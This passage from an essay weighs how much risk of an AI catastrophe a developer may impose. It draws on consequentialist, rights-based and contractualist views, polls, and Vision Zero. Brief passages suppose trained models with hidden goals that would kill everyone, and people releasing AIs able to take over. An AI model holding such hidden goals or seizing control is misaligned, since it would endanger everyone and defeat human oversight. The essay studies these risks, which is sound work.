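Some people would take the risk for the sake of knowledge. Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%, largely out of curiosity. He thought an AI clever enough to be terrifying might also discover the true quantum theory of gravity or explain what came before the Big Bang.

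If the catastrophe is extinction, 2% means 160 million expected deaths, which is a very large loss to risk for answers that most people might never understand. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, attributes to Aaronson a different reason for accepting the risk, that AI might save humanity from other threats. Aaronson did wonder in the original post whether AI could help with other crises, such as climate change and war, but defined the Faust parameter in terms of knowledge alone. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. Aaronson's conclusion was to proceed "with extreme caution".

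This second 2% is a forecast, whereas the Faust parameter is a limit on the risk Aaronson would accept. The forecast was not very scientific. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), Aaronson joked that it was the geometric mean of the estimates two groups of friends would consider sane, about 50% and about 0.1%.

The possibility of saving humanity is a better reason to accept the risks of AI than curiosity is, because it weighs lives that could be saved against lives that could be lost. But if AI is about as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, the two chances roughly cancel out. In that case, a developer that can make destruction less likely by waiting should wait, unless humanity needs rescuing soon.

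### Counting future generations

The same method rules out almost any risk of extinction if it also counts people who have not been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone alive means 8,000 expected deaths. He then replaces today's population with Bostrom's conservative 2013 estimate that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, which raises the expected loss to 10 billion lives.

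Suppose the developer's model would save the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. If each future life counts as much as a present one, that benefit would justify an extinction risk of only about 1 in 1.25 million. The risk from the developer's safeguarded release, 1 in 100,000, would be more than 12 times that limit. Delay also matters much less, because even a century is a small part of such a long future. Bostrom notes that his own 2003 paper concluded that very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

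Two of Bostrom's papers therefore support opposite conclusions, mainly because he counts different people in each. Some philosophers do not accept that preventing a person from ever existing harms anyone, and others doubt that people should act on tiny probabilities of vast losses.

Counting future people can also favour taking the risk. AI might make them safer if it prevented extinction from other causes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. Jones found that if AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future gets more weight. If it also halves the death rate for every later generation, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%. In a simpler example, doubling life expectancy doubles the number of people alive at any time, so someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction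 to achieve it. But these results compare adopting the AI now with never adopting it. If later generations could have the same long lives at much lower risk after a 50-year delay, they would lose almost nothing by waiting.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base their policies on the argument from future generations, because it would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. This may settle how much governments should spend, but not how much risk they should accept for a large benefit. Bostrom's figure of 97% also comes from an analysis that counts only present people.

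### Counting AI systems

If the total includes everyone's wellbeing, it may also have to include that of AI systems. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* that this makes utilitarians at AI companies a danger to humanity. The essay is about total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. On this theory, if AIs could feel more pleasure than people do while using less energy, the best outcome might be for them to get nearly all the world's resources. Bostrom and Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of resources and leave people the rest.

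Hendrycks worries that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a large enough expected benefit, though perhaps none of them would endorse extinction itself. Suppose voters decided to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarian employees who thought this decision would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness might release AIs able to take over, even if that could cause extinction.

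There is little evidence that anyone would do this. The essay lists personal and professional ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. But that is one person's estimate, and ties to a movement are weak evidence of what someone would do in an emergency.

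In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another said that an AI with the wrong goals would not maximise anyone's wellbeing, so even someone who wants a universe full of happy AIs needs developers to solve the safety problem first.

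Another complaint was that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because its conclusions are unwelcome, as they would also have been to slave owners. Hendrycks prefers Eigenism, under which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. One reader replied that, by the theory's own figures, the family dog has about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

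These replies show that utilitarians have good reasons to be careful now, but those reasons depend on what AIs feel and want. If researchers became confident that AIs were both happy and well-meaning, a total utilitarian would have less reason to insist on human survival. A consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by counting only human wellbeing, but then has to explain why the happiness of other beings doesn't matter. This issue does not affect the calculations by Jones and Bostrom, which both leave out AI wellbeing.

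### Who gains and who chooses the numbers

The total expected benefit does not show who gains and who bears the risk. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with nine years left would gain from an immediate launch if the risk of death were below 69%. For a child with 70 years left, the limit would be 22%. At a risk of 40%, launching would raise the 80-year-old's life expectancy but lower the child's, and nobody could compensate the child if it went wrong.

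Consequentialists can respond by giving extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on growth. But they only have that reason if they will share in the gains. Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading AI development and the people who take part in a successful launch might benefit more than others, but he doesn't address that problem in the paper. If most of the gains went to a company's shareholders, poor people would run the same risk of extinction for a much smaller benefit.

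The people making the decision may also have unusual reasons to hurry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. Better safety techniques might fail to make the world safer, because they could persuade such people to launch sooner.

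Whoever does the calculation also has to choose its values. In Jones's first model, changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%, and changing the yearly risk from 1% to 2% cuts it to zero. A developer that wanted to release a model could probably find defensible numbers to justify it. Other people can challenge the numbers in published papers like Jones's and Bostrom's, as they can with HSE's limits. But a company may do the calculation privately, and publishing the numbers does not give anyone else a say in the decision. Häggström complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

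## The view that people have a right not to be put at risk

A consequentialist adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough gain for some people can justify endangering others. Rights theorists object that developers have no right to gamble with other people's lives. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) starts from Kant's idea that every person has dignity and infers that nobody may sacrifice one person for another, or even for many others. Steigleder also holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk of harm by others without a sufficient reason.

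The standard example comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Someone loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person's head and pulls the trigger. The hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the sleeper never finds out. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition because the harm does not happen.

The sleeper has lost nothing, but surely the gunman has seriously wronged the sleeper. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, lists several signs that the gunman infringed a right. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop it, and the state could rightly punish it. Since the sleeper was not harmed, the obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed.

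If people have a right not to be put at risk, a developer that releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone may wrong 8 billion people even if the model harms no one. The physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 may likewise have wronged everyone then alive. Häggström recounts that before the test, physicists were still not certain that a nuclear explosion couldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists who studied the question thought this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Scientists now know that it could not have happened.

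### Whether a risk is a harm

If the atmosphere could never have caught fire, it is not obvious that anyone was ever in danger. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, whose work Steigleder discusses, argues that risk is not itself a harm. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a toxin at work develop a lung disease. Each man either is susceptible to the toxin or is not, and the 25% figure reflects other people's ignorance about which men are. Similarly, whether a trained model will cause a catastrophe may already be settled, in which case the 1 in 10,000 figure reflects its developer's ignorance.

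Another legal scholar, Claire Finkelstein, disagrees and counts exposure to risk as itself a harm. But a right against risk does not depend on who is correct. Perry thinks that people also have an interest in their most important interests being secure, and that rights can protect this too. The roulette example supports him, because the gunman cannot excuse himself by saying that the bullet's position was already fixed once the cylinder stopped.

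### The problem of paralysis

Almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, although the chance is perhaps one in billions. If every risk infringes a right, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may make toast, drive or run a power station. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

A natural solution is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, such as 1 in 500,000. But suppose the gunman first picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet. With six chambers in each revolver, the sleeper's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. It still seems wrong to pull the trigger for fun, and a bystander could still use force to prevent it.

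A threshold also makes it too easy to excuse a risk by spreading it out. In an example from the philosopher David McCarthy, a landowner can dump a toxic chemical in a pond or a river. Dumping it in the pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, while dumping it in the river would give each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. With a threshold of 1 in 500,000, only dumping in the pond would infringe anyone's right. Yet dumping in the river would cause a thousand times the expected harm, and if the risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one person downstream would be harmed.

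Many AI catastrophes would pass the same test. If a catastrophe caused by the developer's system would kill 10,000 people somewhere in the world, each person's risk is far below the threshold. Without the safeguard, the developer could expect to kill an average of one person per release without infringing anyone's right.

McCarthy drops the threshold and accepts that every risk infringes a right, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's supply if there is no time to ask. This infringes the owner's rights, but for a good enough reason. On this view, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million rights instead of one, so it correctly counts as worse than dumping it in the pond.

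But people make toast for trivial reasons. If a wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right not to be put at risk, that right must be weak, and critics complain that McCarthy's solution devalues rights. It would also give people little protection against AI developers, who can usually point to benefits more important than toast.

McCarthy also has to explain why roulette with 100,000 revolvers is worse than making toast, since both infringe a right. His answer is that the gunman intends to impose a risk, while the cook only foresees one. Smith offers two counterexamples. In one, someone with a broken toaster plays roulette on the sleeper because a third party has offered a slice of toast in return. This person doesn't want to endanger anyone, but the act is hardly better than the gunman's. In the other, a neighbour who doesn't like toast switches on the toaster hoping to start a fire.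 The motive is nasty, but breaking the neighbour's fingers to prevent this would be excessive. The point matters for AI because developers don't intend to cause catastrophes either.

### Smith's normalcy account

Smith thinks the mistake is to measure risk only by probability. Risk can also be measured by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the gunman killed the sleeper, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, and adding revolvers only increases the number of chambers it could be in. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is likewise improbable but needs no special explanation. By contrast, if making toast killed the neighbour, people would want to know whether there was faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why nobody put the fire out.

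To make this precise, Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are. The most normal have rank zero, the next most normal have rank one, and so on. The abnormality of a harm is the rank of the most normal situations in which the action causes it, minus the rank of the most normal situations in which someone performs the action. For roulette the result is zero, however many revolvers there are, while for toast it is high. People then have a right that others not do things that could harm them, unless the harm would be abnormal enough. This still requires a threshold, but the gunman can no longer avoid violating the right by playing with more revolvers.

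The account also covers risks spread across many people. If it would be fairly normal for somebody in a group to suffer harm, then it would be fairly normal for at least one particular member to suffer it. The landowner therefore cannot eliminate the risk by dividing it among a million people. If ordinary use of the river sometimes exposes people to a dangerous amount of the chemical, dumping it there infringes the right of everyone downstream.

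Smith accepts, however, the awkward consequence that dumping the chemical might infringe no one's right if a high fence and a law against trespassing kept people away from the river. Anyone harmed would have had to get past the fence, and that would call for explanation. With enough people downstream, there could still be a 63% chance that someone gets past the fence and is harmed. Smith replies that anyone who finds this unacceptable needs a reason other than individual rights to condemn the dumping. He also notes that people could have both a right against risks that are too probable and a right against harms that would be too normal.

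On this account, how an AI safeguard works matters as well as how much it lowers the risk. Suppose training gives one model in 10,000 hidden goals that would lead it to kill everyone, and the developer cannot tell which model it is. Each release is like Russian roulette with 10,000 chambers. A better training method that reduced the rate to one in 100,000 would only add chambers, so the release would still infringe everyone's right. But a catastrophe that could happen only after several independent barriers had failed would need a special explanation, and in that case the release might not infringe anyone's right.

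The developer may be able to choose whichever description of its action suits it. It could say that a catastrophe would always need explaining, just as investigators look for the cause of every plane crash. Smith admits that the result can depend on how much the description includes, and that difficult cases may need a more principled answer. His suggestion about why the right exists is also tentative. He suggests that a person is not fully responsible for a harm that needs outside factors to bring it about. That is plausible for a cook who doesn't know about the faulty wiring, but less so for a developer that expects thieves to attack its servers.

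### Hansson's fair-system test

Some rights theorists instead include the exceptions in the right itself. Steigleder pairs the right against risk with a limited right to do things that impose risks on others. Generally banning some kinds of risk would restrict people's freedom too much, and generally permitting other kinds would leave people with too little protection.

Hansson offers a more definite test. According to him, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving could meet this test because, although drivers endanger one another, most people gain from being able to travel. They can still demand safer roads, as Sweden does with Vision Zero, its policy of ending road deaths. Cooking also meets the test, because each neighbour bears a similar risk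 so that the others can cook. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping person does not, because that person gains nothing from it.

Under Hansson's test, unlike the consequentialist one, a gain to one person cannot make up for another's loss. If launching a superintelligence raised old people's life expectancy but lowered children's, a consequentialist might approve as long as enough people were old. Under Hansson's test, the launch would wrong every child, however many old people it helped.

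Much depends on what counts as the system. If a developer counts its release as part of modern technology as a whole, it can point to benefits for nearly everyone alive, but those benefits don't seem to justify the release's risks, because people could still have electricity and medicine without it. If the system is AI development alone, the developer has to show that it benefits even people who never use AI or who lose their jobs to it. The risks are also less mutual than on the roads, because the developer's staff chose to take part and earn a living from the work, though they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else.

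### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualists, who mostly follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think that people must be able to justify their actions to each affected person individually. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, illustrates this with a driverless train that is about to run over an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but doing so will make the passengers late. The bystander should stop it however many passengers there are, because none of them has a complaint remotely as serious as the man's. Adding up their complaints would be a mistake, because no single person suffers all the delays.

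Contractualists disagree about whether to assess risks by comparing people's prospects beforehand or the harms that some of them will suffer afterwards. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the first approach, discusses a case in which a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Beforehand, each child's prospects are arguably better with the riskier vaccine, so the doctors can justify it to every child. Afterwards, about 1,000 children will have died, and their complaint is much stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg.

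Both approaches have problems. If only people's prospects count, the doctors could no longer justify the riskier vaccine if they knew which 1,000 children it would kill, even though the number of deaths would be the same. Rüger finds this priority for identified people troubling and recommends a modified version of the after-the-event approach. But in its simple form that approach seems to rule out aviation, because a few people will die if air travel continues, while almost everyone who flies would lose only some convenience if it stopped.

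Curran tests both approaches on a hypothetical case involving AI risk. A philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

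Before the event, each citizen can complain only about an extra 1 in 2 million chance of death, while each patient faces certain death. Curran thinks such risks are too small to compete with the patients' claims. A man who sees a child choking across the road should go and help, despite a tiny chance that a car will hit him.

Curran argues that the patients have the stronger claim even when complaints are judged after the event. Fifty expected deaths might seem to outweigh ten, but there is no possible outcome in which 50 people die. Either nobody dies or 100 million do, and treating the patients makes the second outcome more likely by only 1 in 2 million. Contractualists have to discount each citizen's complaint about death almost to nothing because it is so unlikely to arise. Otherwise they would have to leave someone with a terrible migraine to spare a bystander a 1 in 100 billion chance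 of death. Arthur should therefore treat the patients. If the citizens' risks were independent, he could expect about 50 actual deaths, and the research might take priority.

The same reasoning could permit some very dangerous releases. Suppose a safeguarded model would certainly save ten particular patients but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Each patient would have a far stronger complaint against withholding the model than anyone else would have against a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, so a contractualist who compares complaints in Curran's way would seem to favour releasing it.

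Curran's argument doesn't strictly lead there, because it concerns duties to help. Arthur fails to remove a danger that already exists, whereas the developer would create one, and many people think creating a danger needs a stronger justification than failing to remove one. But then the case against the developer rests mostly on that distinction. A contractualist who relies only on comparing individual complaints has surprisingly little to say against a small chance of killing everyone.

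### Consent

People can waive many of their rights, so consent might make a risk acceptable. Häggström imagines taking a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is opening for a ship, and the driver asks, "Shall we try and jump it?" Any sane passenger would decline, since the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

Häggström then compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release GPT-5. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model, the stakes are far greater, and Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives are at stake. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The lack of consent clearly does, but it is less clear that the higher stakes do, because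 the possible benefits of AI are also much greater than saving five minutes.

Consent is harder without an estimate of the risk. Hansson observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Someone who agrees to a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe is also trusting whoever produced the figure.

The main objection to requiring consent is that it gives everyone a veto. A patient who refuses an operation doesn't have it, but nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole world, so one refusal among 8 billion people would have to stop the release. The same rule would have prevented much of the past technological progress that made people richer. Hansson accepts that anything short of a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

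Häggström agrees that the medical model doesn't fit, and calls for democratic consent instead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he thinks neither condition was met in 2025. Even if both were met, voters in one country could not consent for people in another. It is also unclear whether a majority can waive a right that belongs to each person. If two of the three passengers want to jump the bridge, the driver still should not risk the life of the third.

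On most accounts, a right against risk is a right against what other people do. Supporters of AI might say that delay needs consent too, because some people will die without the medicines that AI could discover, but the danger to those people comes from illness, not from the developer that waits. If people also have a right to help, as Steigleder thinks they can, the developer has to weigh that too.

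### What the public would accept

Surveys can at least show whether a majority would agree. The most relevant questions come from a survey of 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the results, which include these:

| Proposal | Response |
|---|---|
| AI should meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation | 94% expect this |
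| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| Delay advanced AI by 50 years | A majority would support it |
| Accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would refuse |

The last result partly supports Häggström's guess that most people would refuse a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse even for the prospect of living to 1,000. Half of the sample refused a smaller offer, though some of them might have accepted a longer life. We can also infer little from it about the developer in the running example, whose risk of 1 in 10,000 per release is a hundred times lower than 1%.

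The aviation standard would be much harder to meet. Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year. For an AI that might kill everyone, 150 expected deaths a year corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1 in 53 million. The developer with the safeguard has a yearly risk of 1 in 25,000, about 2,100 times higher. But the people who chose the aviation standard may not have been thinking about extinction, and someone can want AI to be as safe as flying and still accept a higher risk.

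American polls have mostly measured worry about AI or views on the pace of its development. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC poll also found that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

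Worry doesn't show how much risk people would tolerate. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps these voters accept the risk, feel that they can do nothing about it, or did not take the question literally. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", but the question was about AI developed without proper safeguards. The institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI.

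A developer can use a poll to estimate how many people would refuse the risk, but answering a pollster is not consenting to be endangered. A person's Faust parameter, the chance of catastrophe they would accept for the sake of knowledge, also doesn't settle what risk they may impose on anyone else.

### Compensation when no one survives

Some rights theorists, including McCarthy, think that a person who infringes a right for a good reason still owes compensation. For example, someone who takes a neighbour's drug in an emergency should pay for it afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers when people can justify risky but beneficial routine activities to one another. Compensation can help justify these activities because they continue. A factory that injures a few people each year can pay them out of its earnings, so that they share in the benefits.

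A promise to compensate victims is worthless if the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. The promise therefore gives the developer no reason to be careful. After a smaller catastrophe, the developer could pay the victims' families, but it might not have enough money, and the dead would get nothing.

The alternative is to pay people for the risk itself, before anyone knows what will happen. At HSE's 2003 price, paying everyone on Earth for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would cost more than £1 trillion per release, or about £107 billion with the safeguard. But if the same rule applied to everyone, paralysis would return. A cook would owe each endangered neighbour about a tenth of a penny for a one in a billion risk, and working out who was owed what would cost far more.

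Payment would also not replace consent. At the same price, the gunman with 100,000 revolvers would owe the sleeper £2.23, but leaving that money by the bed would not entitle him to pull the trigger.

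## The view that the harm itself should be eliminated

If neither large benefits nor payment entitles a developer to endanger people who never agreed to the risk, perhaps it should aim for no harm at all rather than an acceptable amount. On this view, a developer that has cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100,000 has made progress but is still obliged to eliminate the remaining risk.

Supporters of zero targets point out that police forces do not aim for ten murders next year, even though everyone expects some. Such a target would treat ten murders as acceptable. Supporters think the same is true of any target above zero for preventable deaths from roads, machines and chemicals.

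They also fear that people stop trying once they reach a tolerated level. Emmit Nelson, who chaired a task force on accidents in the American construction industry, imagined a company with 100 workers and five serious injuries in a year. The owner sets a goal of no more than two for the next year. Nelson argued that on the first working day of January, all 100 workers can think it acceptable to get hurt, because the goal still allows two injuries.

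Something similar to Nelson's invented example happened with benzene. In 1987, seven years after the Supreme Court struck down its first attempt, the American workplace regulator again set a limit of 1 part per million. It considered anything lower too expensive for the petrochemical, coke and coal industries. Those industries employed only 2.2% of the workers exposed to benzene. The rest, about 230,000 people, had weaker protection than their employers could have afforded. This is an argument against fixed limits more than against ALARP, because a British employer would still have had to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

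### Removing the hazard

Engineers have a more practical reason to prefer elimination, which is that safeguards fail. In June 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a chemist at another company, argued that simple measures would have made the accident much less severe, since the plant kept large quantities of flammable chemicals close to occupied buildings. The title of his 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak", sums up the lesson.

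Kletz called this approach inherent safety. Chemical engineers now divide it into four strategies. A company can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it in a less dangerous form, or simplify the plant so that operators make fewer mistakes.

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed 2,259 people by the official count. The gas, methyl isocyanate, was a chemical intermediate that the plant made and stored in large quantities. The company could have made the same product from the same raw materials without producing the gas, or it could have stored far less of it. Instead, it relied on safety equipment, some of which was out of use on the night of the leak.

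Removing a hazard also protects better against people who want to cause harm. Keeping sparks away from explosives does little to stop terrorists, who can bring their own detonators. Similarly, someone who steals an AI model may be able to strip out its safeguards, but would have to train it in any dangerous skill it had never learned.

Complete inherent safety is rare, so engineers usually speak of "inherently safer" designs. Companies also resist the cost. Investigators of a fatal 2008 accident at a West Virginia chemical plant found that the plant stored up to 90,000 kg of methyl isocyanate, almost twice as much as had escaped at Bhopal. The plant's owners had considered safer alternatives and rejected them as too expensive.

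Workplace safety specialists use a longer version of the ISO/IEC ranking, called the hierarchy of controls, which puts the most reliable measures first:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Substitute something less dangerous.
3. Use engineering controls, such as guards and ventilation.
4. Use administrative controls, such as training and warning signs.
5. Give workers protective equipment.

The 1989 European directive on workplace safety likewise requires employers to replace dangerous things with safer ones. But the hierarchy of controls only sets the order in which a company should try safety measures. It doesn't require the company to close if it can't eliminate the hazard, so someone who thinks some risk is tolerable can accept the whole hierarchy.

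### Sweden's Vision Zero

Vision Zero, which the Swedish parliament adopted in October 1997, is the best-known attempt to base a policy on eliminating a harm. Its long-term goal is that nobody dies or is seriously injured in road traffic. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, explain that its supporters regard every severe crash as an avoidable failure. Earlier policies had accepted deaths so that people could travel.

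Before 1997, experts blamed road users for about 95% of crashes, so the authorities concentrated on changing how people drove. The planners behind Vision Zero assumed that people would always make mistakes and tried to stop those mistakes from killing anyone. Sweden put barriers down the middle of many rural roads to keep drivers who drifted across the centre line from hitting oncoming traffic. It gave these roads three lanes, with the middle lane alternating between directions so that drivers could still overtake. This cut deaths on those roads by about 80%. Sweden also built more roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes than traffic lights but fewer deaths, because drivers go more slowly.

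Vision Zero places ultimate responsibility for safety on "system designers", the authorities that build and run roads and the companies that make vehicles. Road users must still obey the law, but if they break it and people die, the designers have to change the system. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a catastrophe by saying that a customer broke its terms of use.

This responsibility is mostly moral. The Swedish government declined a proposal to write it into law, after disagreements about who counted as a designer and who would bear the costs. A moral duty is probably not enough. The trailer engineers whom Van der Burg and Van Gorp studied felt responsible for obeying traffic law and for making the trailers strong and economical, but not for making them safer than the law required.

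Under Vision Zero, the Swedish government still weighs safety against cost, but it is supposed to regard each compromise as temporary. A road that has no barrier because barriers are too expensive is still unsatisfactory, and someone should fix it when money or better technology allows. The policy does not promise that no one will die, since Sweden could have kept that promise only by stopping all traffic in 1997.

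ALARP is closer to the goal of zero harm than it first appears. Hansson classifies both as "improvement principles", which tell people to make things safer whenever they can. He contrasts them with fixed limits and cost-benefit analysis, which can make a compromise look like a satisfactory result. However, a goal of zero harm is harder to weaken through reinterpretation. Hansson complains that regulators have weakened ALARP in this way by treating small risks as needing no further reduction, even when the reduction would be cheap.

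In legal terms, Vision Zero is closer to an obligation of conduct than to an obligation of result. It would let the developer release a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, provided the developer kept trying to remove the remaining risk. Anyone who thinks the model should not be released until the risk is gone needs a stricter principle than the one Sweden adopted.

### Whether an unreachable goal can be rational

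In interviews with 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Management textbooks commonly advise organisations to set only attainable goals, and some critics conclude that a goal nobody can reach is irrational.

This criticism assumes that goals can be irrational. On a common philosophical view, an action is rational if it serves a person's goals, but the goals themselves are neither rational nor irrational. Rosencrantz (2006), in *Rational policy goals*, replies that people set goals in order to achieve something, so a goal is irrational if it cannot guide what they do. To guide action, a goal must be precise and motivating, and progress towards it must be possible and measurable.

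A goal can meet these conditions even if nobody will ever fully achieve it. Political movements have long pursued liberty and justice without expecting to achieve either completely. Vision Zero does well on the third condition because there are many ways to reduce road deaths. It does less well on the others. It has no deadline, so it can never officially fail, and officials cannot use it to judge whether they have made progress if deaths fall while serious injuries rise. Rosencrantz leaves open whether Vision Zero motivates people, but concludes that it meets all four conditions at least minimally and is therefore rational.

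The psychological evidence is mixed. People generally try harder when a goal is difficult, but they may give up if it is too difficult. The safety consultant Robert Long argued in 2012 that "zero harm" goals in mining and construction make workers cynical and prepare them for failure. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues reply that businesses sometimes set nearly impossible "stretch goals" to encourage original thinking. Neither argument shows how road engineers respond to a target of zero.

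Rosencrantz's test is also easy to pass. It shows that aiming for zero is not irrational, but a more precise goal, such as halving deaths within ten years, would pass too. The usual answer is to have both, with zero as the permanent aim and interim targets to guide the work.

Rosencrantz's example of a goal that fails the test is reducing pollution to a level too low to measure accurately. Eliminating the risk of an AI catastrophe may be similar. Swedish officials can count deaths each year, whereas a developer has to rely on risk factors, such as how often its safeguards fail.

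### Thirteen objections

The handbook by Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues includes a review of the arguments against Vision Zero. The review's three authors identify 13 arguments and judge six of them useful. Two of the three also edited the handbook, so these judgments come from supporters of Vision Zero.

The six useful objections mostly concern how governments carry out the policy. Officials may neglect less serious injuries or set no deadlines or interim targets. Some safety devices may make drivers careless. Nobody can hold the system designers to account. Enforcement can also fall unfairly on some groups. In 2017, police in New York, which had adopted Vision Zero in 2014, confiscated more than 900 electric bikes from delivery workers, most of them immigrants, although there was little evidence that the bikes were causing serious injuries.

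The remaining useful objection, which matters most for AI, is that having few accidents does not show that a disaster is unlikely, because small accidents and large ones often have different causes. A nuclear plant can prevent falls and burns without making a meltdown any less likely. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig had reportedly gone six years without an injury before it exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers. Similarly, an AI company might eliminate embarrassing answers from its chatbot and learn almost nothing about the chance of a catastrophe.

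The review rejects seven arguments, five because they misdescribe Vision Zero and two because they do not support their conclusions. One of these two is that road deaths are acceptable because drivers choose to take the risk, as skiers do. The review answers that most victims wanted to travel, not to take risks, and had no safer way to get where they were going. This answer is convincing and applies even more strongly to people who have never used AI but could die in an AI catastrophe.

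The review is less fair to critics who say that Vision Zero puts safety above everything else. It calls this a misunderstanding, since supporters accept temporary compromises. But Claes Tingvall, who had a decisive role in creating the policy, wrote with Narelle Haworth in 1999 that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Critics who took this literally were responding to a position he had stated. The policy is easier to defend if it allows temporary compromises, but it then requires less.

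The review also rejects the charge of paternalism, because measures such as alcohol locks, which stop a drunk driver from starting a car, protect other people. That answer doesn't cover seat belts or bicycle helmets, which mainly protect the wearer, although both are older than Vision Zero.

### What happened on the roads

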